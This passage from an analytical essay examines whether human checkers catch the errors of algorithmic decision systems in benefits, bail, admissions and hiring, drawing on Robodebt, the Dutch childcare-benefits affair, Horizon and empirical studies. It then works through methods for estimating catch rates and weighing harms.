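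Correcting an error usually takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it, so choosing the right checkers may matter more than offering them bonuses.

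Officials who doubt a result may also lack the time to check it or the authority to change it. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 flagged claims a day and a proper check takes 20 minutes. In a seven-hour day the caseworker can check 21 claims and must accept the model's result on the other 39 without a proper check. If only disagreeing requires a supervisor's signature, the caseworker has another reason to let a doubtful result stand.

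Even people who intervene may change the wrong results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles and received recommendations from a statistical model or another person. The two sources were, by design, almost equally accurate. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while 184 others could adjust it.

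The participants who could adjust the model's recommendations changed 63% of them, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it recommended. But they changed only 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentile points, compared with 64% of the rest. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by an average of 9.6 points if it was in that quarter and 11.3 points if it wasn't. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that could not intervene.

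These differences are small, and the participants were not experts. The likely explanation is that they saw the same facts as the model, and predictions tend to go badly wrong when those facts are misleading. For example, a pupil who looks weak on paper but did brilliantly will get a low prediction that seems reasonable. To catch that kind of error, an office's checker needs information the model did not have.

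### When professionals do not defer

Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias than volunteers in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public dropped their own answer to follow wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. That experiment did not test whether people overlook problems when the AI gives no warning.

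*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test, conducted in admissions at a selective American university. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and, for each of 19,545 applications, randomly chose which model's 1-to-10 score the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Within this group, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error still allows an effect of about one percentage point, which would be substantial because only about 4% of the group got in.

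Other professionals use scores selectively. Lee and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges there gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores but were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. They also relied on the scores less over time. Child-protection screeners have similarly resisted faulty scores.

None of this shows that professionals will catch most errors. An admissions officer who ignores every score avoids being misled by wrong ones but loses the benefit of the rest. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A clerk with a long queue who sees only the model's result is much less able to catch its errors.

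### Why the people affected rarely object

When staff miss an error, only the person affected is likely to notice it, and they may have little chance of getting it corrected.

An agency that stops a benefit normally has to show why. If it treats the model's output as sufficient proof, the claimant has to disprove that output, perhaps with records that only the agency or a former employer holds. Claimants who cannot get those records will lose the benefit even when the output is wrong.

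A claimant who doesn't know the reasons for a decision doesn't know what to disprove. Someone who learns that the agency recorded her March earnings as £900 can show a payslip for £90. If she learns only that she is ineligible, she may assume the agency knows something about the rules that she doesn't.

A fault that affects many people can also look like bad luck to each of them. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and may reasonably conclude that someone else was better. Claimants seldom know one another, so they can't compare letters and notice that the same thing happened to all of them.

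Appeals may not reveal a repeated error. Suppose a system misreads one type of payslip and wrongly refuses 500 of 50,000 claims. If 15 of those claimants appeal and ten different reviewers hear the cases, each reviewer corrects one or two mistakes that seem isolated. The other 485 refusals stand, and the system keeps misreading the payslips.

Official inquiries have documented how these problems combined in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

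### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia used the Robodebt scheme to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the software took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The software would therefore treat an honest claimant as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

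The department asked people to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and claimed a debt from those who didn't. Staff used to check such mismatches by hand. Without that step, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. From 2017, a tribunal member began setting debts aside on that ground. The tribunal did not publish those rulings and the department did not appeal them, so each helped only one claimant. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it before the court could rule. Another claimant, Deanna Amato, persisted with her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis.

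In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its July 2023 report.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. From 2013, it used a model trained on past applications to choose which new ones staff should check. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why the model gave an application a high score.

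The model was only part of the problem. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a family could lose a full year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. When parents asked for their files, officials gave them largely blacked-out pages. The highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019.

The pattern emerged because a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented many parents who had used the same childcare agency and could compare their cases. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 of these families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament then pressed for more documents. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents had been wronged,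 but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

From 1999, the British Post Office required the self-employed subpostmasters who ran its branches to use Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the shortfalls, and until 2015 it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. According to Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, the faults led to more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many subpostmasters who rang the helpline were told that nobody else was having trouble.

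The error came to light after 555 subpostmasters sued together and obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known faults. In December 2019, 20 years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court ruled that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the victims, telling the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position.

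English law made the evidence harder to contest. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Since the repeal of that rule, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, according to the government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A subpostmaster who had no access to Fujitsu's records could hardly produce such evidence.

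Reform has been slow. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, according to Westminster Brief. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Courts would have had to satisfy themselves that computer evidence was reliable whenever a party reasonably challenged it. She withdrew the amendment because ministers preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, objected that this would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, according to Parallel Parliament.

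Abolishing the presumption would not have been enough on its own to prevent the Post Office convictions. The government attributes them to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and a different legal test can't help a defendant if the other side hides the records.

### What carries over to learned models

Robodebt applied a bad formula, and Horizon was an accounting program with bugs. Only the Dutch case involved a model that learned from data, and much of the harm there came from rules and decisions that people made. The three cases are therefore poor evidence of how often learned models make mistakes.

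The three cases are better evidence of what happens after a mistake. In each, the person affected had to disprove the institution's claim without the necessary information, and individual complaints did not stop the practice. These problems do not depend on how the software works.

An error by a learned model can be harder to prove than one in a simple rule like Robodebt's income averaging, where anyone who understood the rule could explain the fault with one payslip. If a model gives a claimant a 30% risk of fraud and the claimant turns out to be honest, the score may still be right, because seven in ten people with that score should be honest. The fault may show up only across hundreds of cases. No single claimant can see all of those cases, but the office can, so it has to check them for errors.

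### Estimating the catch rate

A low number of appeals may mean that a model makes few mistakes or that few people contest them. To find out which, the office using the model needs to re-examine decisions that nobody appealed.

Suppose an office issues 10,000 refusals. People appeal against 300 of them, and the office reverses 120. Reviewers then check a random sample of 400 from the other 9,700 refusals and find that 32, or 8%, were wrong. At that rate, about 776 of the 9,700 would be wrong.

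| | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Not appealed | 9,700 | about 776 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 896 | 120 |

Appeals catch only 120 of the 896 wrong refusals, or about 13%, even though 40% of appeals succeed. A manager who looked only at the reversals would think that 1.2% of refusals were wrong, when the real figure is about 9%.

With a sample of 400, the margin of error on the 8% is about 2.7 percentage points. The number of wrong refusals that nobody appealed could therefore be from about 520 to 1,030, which puts the catch rate between 10% and 19%. This estimate is precise enough to show that appeals miss most of the errors. Reviewing the sample at half an hour per file would take one person about five weeks.

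Reviewers should not see the model's result, or automation bias could affect the review too. The office can mix in some approved claims so that reviewers don't know which result they are checking. If reviewers wrongly fault 3% of correct refusals, about 11 of the 32 apparent errors are false alarms, and the catch rate is closer to 19%. A second reviewer who independently read every file the first one faulted would catch many of these false alarms. The table also assumes that all 180 failed appeals deserved to fail, so the office should re-examine some of those.

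The office should calculate the catch rate for each group, because a group with less access to appeals can be left with more uncorrected errors even when the model's error rate is the same for every group. Suppose two groups of the same size each receive 448 of the 896 wrong refusals. If appeals correct 90 in one group and 30 in the other, the catch rates are 20% and 7%, and the groups are left with 358 and 418 uncorrected errors. An audit of the model's output alone would miss this difference.

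Wrong approvals need a separate sample because people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour.

### Planting test errors

The re-review covers only decisions that have already gone out, so it can't show how many of the model's errors staff corrected beforehand. An office can measure that by planting cases where it knows the model's result is wrong. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

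If staff correct 35 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 35%, give or take 9 points. Suppose appeals then catch 13% of the errors that staff let through. The combined catch rate is:

0.35 + (1 − 0.35) × 0.13 = 0.43, or 43%

If the model decides alone, the staff's contribution is zero and only the 13% remains.

The planted cases must resemble the model's real mistakes. If the office plants only absurd results, such as a pensioner with a birth date in 2019, it will overestimate how many subtle errors staff catch. Some planted errors should be detectable only by opening an attached document or phoning the claimant, with a colleague ready to answer as the claimant. Staff should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful, so the measured catch rate is probably an upper limit.

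Tests should not harm anyone. The office should invent the claimants rather than put a false result on a real person's file. It should block payments, letters and reports to other agencies for those cases, and check that the block works before the test begins. One named person should keep the list of planted cases, withdraw each case as soon as a staff member decides it, and delete it from the statistics and any data that might later train a model. The office should add few enough cases that real claimants don't wait longer. Using the results to discipline individuals would encourage staff to look for tests instead of checking claims.

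### Human errors that nobody contests

Human errors also go unchallenged. A rejected job applicant seldom learns whether the manager misread the CV, and a defendant jailed before trial can't prove that they would have returned for it. An office that reviews only the model's decisions will therefore make the model look worse than the staff, simply because nobody checked the staff's decisions.

The office should run the same re-review on decisions that staff made without the model. Suppose people appealed against 400 of 10,000 such refusals and won 160 appeals, and a sample of 400 from the rest contains 40 wrong refusals. That implies about 960 uncorrected errors and a catch rate of 160 out of 1,120, or about 14%. The catch rate is almost the same as with the model. More errors went uncorrected among the staff's decisions, but samples of this size are too small to rule out chance as the reason.

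Even when human and machine errors are caught at the same rate, they can fall on people differently. Officials make different mistakes, so someone wrongly refused by one caseworker may get a fair decision from another. A faulty model will usually refuse the same person again, including at any other agency that uses it.

A software fault is easier to repair once somebody finds it, however, because the office can search for every case it affected. After Australia abandoned income averaging, officials could identify about 381,000 people who had paid A$751 million towards unlawful debts. An office could not search this way for every claim that a tired caseworker misjudged. To find the cases a software fault affected, it has to keep each case's inputs, the model's result and the version of the model that produced it.

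## Weighing corrected bias against uncaught errors

To weigh the bias a model would correct against the errors nobody would catch, an office can calculate the expected harm per case:

harm = e × [q × k + (1 − q) × c]

The error rate is e, the catch rate is q, the harm of a corrected error is k, and the harm of an uncorrected one is c. The office uses these values to calculate the expected harm from its staff's decisions and from the model's, separately for each group. It estimates e by comparing staff and the model on the same cases, and q by re-reviewing decisions that nobody appealed. Reviewing files can't determine k and c, so the office has to choose them. Only their ratio affects whether staff or the model does less harm.

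### A fairer model that does slightly more harm

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A benefits office receives equal numbers of valid claims from groups A and B. Staff wrongly refuse 8% of A's claims and 16% of B's, and someone later corrects half of these errors. The model wrongly refuses 8% of each group's claims, but someone corrects only 10% of its errors. A wrongful refusal counts as 2 units of harm if it is corrected, for the weeks without money, and 10 if it stands.

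The average harm is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 units for a staff error and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 units for a model error.

| Harm per valid claim | Staff | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8% × 6 = 0.48 | 8% × 9.2 = 0.736 |
| Group B | 16% × 6 = 0.96 | 8% × 9.2 = 0.736 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.736 |

The model closes the gap and makes a third fewer errors, but it does slightly more harm overall. Of every 1,000 valid claims, staff wrongly refuse 120, and 60 of those refusals stand. The model wrongly refuses 80, but 72 of those refusals stand.

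The benefit of correcting bias equals the harm from uncaught errors if people catch 12.5% of the model's errors. The average also doesn't show how harm shifts between the groups. B's expected harm falls by nearly a quarter, while A's rises by more than half. Group A's error rate stays the same, but its errors are much less likely to be corrected, so it would avoid a loss only if people caught 50% of the model's errors, as they do with the staff's.

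### How easily the answer changes

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | The model does less harm if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Model's catch rate | 10% | above 12.5% |
| Staff's catch rate | 50% | below 48.3% |
| Model's error rate | 8% | below 7.8% |
| Staff's error rate for group B | 16% | above 16.5% |
| Harm of a corrected error | 2 | above 2.3 |
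| Harm of an uncorrected error | 10 | below 8.7 |
| Group B's share of valid claims | 50% | above 53.3% |

A small change in any one of these reverses the result. An office that estimates its rates from a few hundred files will have margins of error much wider than that change, so in this example the two sides are too close to call.

Some inputs could be far from their assumed values. The staff's catch rate is the most likely to be wrong, since an office that has never re-reviewed its own decisions may assume that somebody notices human mistakes. If people catch only 10% of the staff's errors too, the staff's average harm rises to 1.104 and the model is better by a third. Group B's share matters almost as much. A disadvantaged group is often a minority, and if B makes only 20% of the valid claims, the staff's average harm falls to 0.576. The model then needs a catch rate of 35% to break even,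 because most claimants belong to the group that gains nothing from the switch.

The office can also catch more of the model's errors. If it re-examined a random one in six of the model's refusals that nobody had successfully appealed, and found every error among them, the catch rate would rise from 10% to 25%. The model's average harm would fall to 0.64, clearly below the staff's. The comparison should include the cost of that review, which may be less than the cost of finding a more accurate model.

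### Needless bail against missed court dates

The example covers only wrong refusals. The office has to repeat the calculation for wrong approvals, with their own rates and harms, and then decide how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. Data from the Dane County bail trial show how much can depend on that choice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave each mistaken release a weight of 1 and each unnecessary cash bail a weight of w. They tested values of w from 0.01 to 100 to find where the evidence clearly favoured either the judge alone or the tool alone. It favoured the judge from 1.63 upwards when the outcome was a missed court date, and from 0.35 upwards when it was a violent offence. Below those thresholds neither was clearly better, so the tool was not clearly better at any weight tested.

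The threshold for violent offences is lower because they were rarer, occurring in about 5% of cases, compared with 18% for missed court dates. Suppose those rates applied to the people whom the judge released but for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Following the tool would then mean about 19 needless cash bails for every violent offence it correctly predicted, but fewer than five for every missed court date. The tool's extra strictness about violence could therefore be worthwhile only if a needless bail counts for very little compared with a violent offence.

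A weight above 1.63 is easy to defend for a poor defendant, because someone who can't raise bail stays in jail, while a missed court date may only delay the case. Bail does much less harm to a defendant who can pay at once. The thresholds also don't show differences between groups, since the results for white defendants and for women were ambiguous on missed court dates and new crimes.

These results are interim, and the threshold for missed court dates seems inconsistent with the study's finding that the tool made clearly more errors in total than the judge on that outcome. That finding would imply a threshold of 1 or less. The weights also don't distinguish between errors that a later hearing corrected and errors that stood. An office that knows how often its errors are caught can improve the comparison by weighting the two differently.

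### Errors that fall on the same people everywhere

The formula gives the same total whether errors are spread across many people or concentrated on a few. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 8% of them, making 2,400 wrong refusals in total. All three lenders will refuse about five of the same people if they judge independently, but 800 if they share one model.

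The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that this concentration is itself a moral problem. They accept that a single employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason usually doesn't wrong that person, because employers have no duty to applicants to choose efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness. But when much of a sector applies the same arbitrary rule, the people it excludes have nowhere else to go, and a harm that large needs a justification that an arbitrary rule can't provide.

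Such a rule can arise by accident. If the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to default on their loans, a model may mark down everyone who studied there, and could still pass every test of equal treatment between racial groups. Competing suppliers may not solve the problem, because models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. Creel and Hellman suggest preventing one company's algorithms from dominating a sector and adding some randomness to decisions.

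Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that *monoculture*, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, changes who is left out rather than how many, because sharing a model doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many models the employers use. A candidate who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, once the first firm has hired its favourite. They also doubt that monoculture makes the exclusion of a whole racial group more likely in general, although it would if every available model were extremely biased against some group. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly finds that shared advice poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models, though overall welfare can stay high even if the same people keep losing out.

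Hedden and Raghavan concede that their argument fails when each firm takes everyone above a fixed score. Benefits and bail decisions are much closer to that case than to a contest for 90 jobs. A benefits office that wrongly refuses one claimant doesn't pay another instead, and a court that needlessly jails one defendant doesn't release another. Creel and Hellman's objection is therefore strongest in these public services and weaker in hiring, where another applicant usually gets the job. Even in hiring, repeated rejection is a burden. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who made four applications through pymetrics were rejected every time.

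An office can allow for this by raising c for people who have no alternative. Suppose half the people the model wrongly refuses will meet the same model elsewhere, and an uncorrected error does them 20 units of harm instead of 10. The average c rises to 15, and the model's break-even catch rate rises from 12.5% to 46%. To estimate how many people are in that position, the office needs to know which neighbouring agencies or competing employers use the same supplier.

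### Harm that no correction can undo

The value of a high catch rate depends on corrections arriving in time. A claimant who wins an appeal after four months gets the missing payments, but she does not get back the home she lost in the second month. In such cases k is almost as large as c.

Under the formula, irreversible harm can be a reason to use the model, although it is often given as a reason to keep people in charge. If k and c are both 10, catching an error does not reduce the harm, so only the error rate matters. In the benefits example, the staff's decisions would then cause an average harm of 1.2 and the model's 0.8. The case for human decisions is strongest when harm builds up slowly and a correction can stop it. When the harm is immediate, it is more important to prevent the error, or to delay acting on the decision until someone has checked it.

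Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Staff in a large office are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once, but a faulty software update can affect every case. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a fault that makes the model wrongly refuse 60% of valid claims for the whole year. The expected error rate rises from 8% to about 9%, and the model's average harm from 0.736 to about 0.83. A fault that large might be noticed sooner than scattered errors, which would reduce the harm. However, testing the model on past cases would not reveal this risk, so the office has to use judgement to decide how much to allow for it.

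### Who chooses the weights

Comparing the averages of 0.736 and 0.72 treats a unit of harm to group A as equal to a unit of harm to group B, which is a moral choice. If harm to B counted 1.15 times as much, perhaps because B was already worse off, the model would be the better option. An office that cared only about the group that fares worst would also choose the model, since it lowers the highest harm to any group from 0.96 to 0.736.

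People who care about fairness can disagree about whether to use an algorithm even when it leaves no group worse off. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical screening programme for diabetic eye disease in which trained staff detect 90% of serious cases. An algorithm would detect 97% of them in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Both groups would benefit, but the algorithm would create a gap between them. A strict egalitarian would reject it because it increases inequality. A moderate egalitarian might allow it, but would see a duty to keep trying to narrow the gap. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, could accept the inequality because the prospects of the group with the lower detection rate would still improve.

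The office's manager is badly placed to settle such questions alone, because wrong payments come out of the office's budget and the manager may underestimate the harm of a wrong refusal. A supplier has an interest in weights that favour its product. People who have been wrongly refused know more than either about the harm it does, including debts and missed rent that never appear in a case file. A publicly accountable body should set the weights after hearing from these people, and before anyone knows which side the weights will favour.

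A panel often doesn't need to agree on exact values. With the error and catch rates in the example, the model does less harm only if an uncorrected refusal is less than about 4.3 times as bad as a corrected one. Panel members who can't choose between ratios of 6 and 20 can still agree that the staff do less harm. If their views range from 3 to 8, the answer depends on the weights chosen, and the office should say so publicly.

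### Whether a biased model is easier to repair

So far the comparison has treated both sides as fixed. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that an algorithm's bias can be easier to detect and correct than a person's. An algorithm's objective and training data can be written down and examined, whereas people may hide their reasons or not know them. Their argument depends on rules that require developers to keep these records and let others inspect them. Without such rules, they warn, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect.

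Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies of racial bias, a matched-application study of employers and the study of the health model trained to predict cost. According to the version of the column reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people*, the employer study was hard to act on because it found bias on average without showing which firms were responsible, and because training against unconscious bias seems to have only a modest effect. The health model was easier to fix. The researchers offered health systems free help building an unbiased version, and many accepted.

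Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find when firms share one algorithm, because the results follow directly from a single ranking. When firms use many algorithms, the results depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. The uniformity that worries Creel and Hellman could therefore also help an investigator.

The health researchers, however, had detailed medical records and the manufacturer's cooperation, which few practitioners have. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that people who probe a model without permission may lose access or face legal threats. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that competition is making companies more secretive about their data and designs, although some developers publish parts of their models. New York City's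 experience shows that a legal duty to audit doesn't guarantee much either.

This reply weakens the claim about repair more than the claim about detection. An office can submit 1,000 matched pairs to a model in an afternoon, which it could never do with a caseworker. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible even when a company refuses access to its model. An office that holds its own case files and outcomes already has some of that data. It can also judge human and machine decisions by the same standard. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a method to look for unjustified advantages among similarly qualified people, whether a person or an algorithm decided and whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

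The office usually depends on the supplier to repair the model. It can move the cut-off, stop using the score for some cases or cancel the contract, but it can't retrain a model it doesn't control. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that American disparate impact law encourages decision-makers to look for less discriminatory alternatives that work equally well. Searching for one often means training and comparing many models, and an office that receives only scores can't do that. The paper also lists other obstacles to audits, including auditors' financial ties to the companies they examine and the difficulty of checking what companies report about themselves.

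The comparison is also somewhat unfair to people. Mullainathan compares a repaired algorithm with people whose attitudes are hard to change, but an office can change its procedures, for instance by hiding names, without changing anyone's attitudes.

The office can include the chance of repair in its comparison. In the benefits example, suppose the supplier might remove a quarter of the model's errors after a year, which would reduce the average harm from 0.736 to 0.552. Over three years, the staff's harm per valid claim would total 2.16 if they don't improve. The model's total would be 2.208 without the repair and 1.84 with it. The model is therefore the better choice if the chance of a successful repair is above 13%.

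The chance of a future repair is close to zero if the supplier has no obligation to act. Before relying on one, the office should have a contract that gives it the scores and the information it needs to test them, sets a deadline for fixing any bias the office finds, and lets the office leave without penalty if the supplier misses that deadline.

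## Deciding when a person may overrule the model

An office that adopts a model has to decide what happens when an official disagrees with it. An override can correct a mistake that the model could not detect, but it can also restore the bias that the model was meant to remove. The result depends on whether officials have useful information that the model lacks, and on whether they use it well.

### What judges' overrides achieved in one city

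*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant and recommended jail for the riskiest 16% or so. Judges could override it for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing. Overall, they overrode about 18% of its recommendations.

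A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a rearrest, if the 85% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated their outcomes much as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

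At equal release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the 90% and 10% figures unchanged.

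The finding about random release is much less certain than the finding about the tool. The published errors imply that between about 42% and 97% of judges did worse than random release, and that at least 78% did worse than the tool. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, so the judges were not simply concentrating on the most serious risks.

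The city's judges also seem to have jailed many of the wrong people. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since they released 83% of defendants, that implies the people they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%. The margin of error on the 9% is wide, though, so the jailed group may have been no safer than the released one.

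These results don't settle the matter for other courts. In Dane County, the tool would have done worse than the judge.

### What the better judges knew

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which judges were in the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues used a looser grouping to study what set better judges apart. They counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the tool.

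High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and in similar-looking cases, and they gave similar weight to the facts the tool used. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no clear difference.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information the tool left out. The researchers modeled each group's usual decisions from the recorded facts. Low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, while high-skill judges did better than theirs, so the high-skill judges' departures from habit probably reflected something real about the defendant.

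Low-skill judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race. They also set money bail less often, and more often required supervision or drug treatment.

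High-skill judges were also better at ignoring irrelevant events. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

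Accuracy and fairness tended to go together. About a third of all judges had a smaller unwarranted disparity than the tool, and judges who were more accurate than the tool were more likely to be in that third. This is evidence against the idea that the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

### Hiring, sentencing and experiments

Managers who overrule a hiring test seem to do no better than most of these judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often than others with similar applicants made worse hires on average. The paper concludes that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. However, a central measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, so a manager who cared more about something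 else could look worse than they were.

Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants with high risk scores. The tool did not bring the public safety gains its designers expected, as Lee and colleagues note in summarising research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. But the judges may have judged the risk correctly and shown mercy anyway, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy even though young people reoffend more. Angelova and colleagues note that sentencing judges may pursue several aims, whereas the bail judges in their study could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. An office should therefore decide which aims can justify an override before it counts any override as a mistake.

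Experiments suggest that the value of overrides depends on whether the person or the model is better at the task. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also typically fell short of the better of the two in tasks that involved making a decision. The experiments predate current AI models, but the pattern fits the bail study, in which most judges worsened the results of a model that predicted better than they did.

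Field studies have found that professionals rely heavily on their own information. In the admissions experiment, it made little difference which of the two models' scores officers saw, and Lee and colleagues found no consistent effect even when the scores were far apart. They also describe a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using information the algorithm lacked. The low-skill judges show that officials with extra information do not always use it well.

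### Choosing an override rule

The loosest rule is to treat the model's output as advice and leave the decision to officials. This suits work where officials know important facts that the database lacks, or where the law lets them weigh several aims. It also makes it harder for them to blame the model. But if officials ignore the advice, as the admissions officers largely seem to have done, any bias in their decisions remains and the office has paid for a model that changes little.

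Requiring written reasons to depart from a default recommendation means that officials who disagree with it must do extra work. The effect of this rule depends on how easily they can avoid that work. In Kentucky, a judge could reject a recommendation to release a defendant without money bail by saying a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk". Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Gaps in leniency opened between Black and white defendants with identical scores, where there had been no consistent gap before.

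If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. (In a 2025 version of the paper, which concentrates on the average effect, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, down from the earlier figure of 50%.)

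Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. A system can therefore treat groups unequally even if each judge treats them alike. Suppose one judge has 900 white and 100 Black defendants with a lenient recommendation and overrides it for 10% of each group. Another has 500 of each and overrides it for 40% of each group. Together they override the recommendation for 21% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political protection from the recommendation, though the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county was rural.

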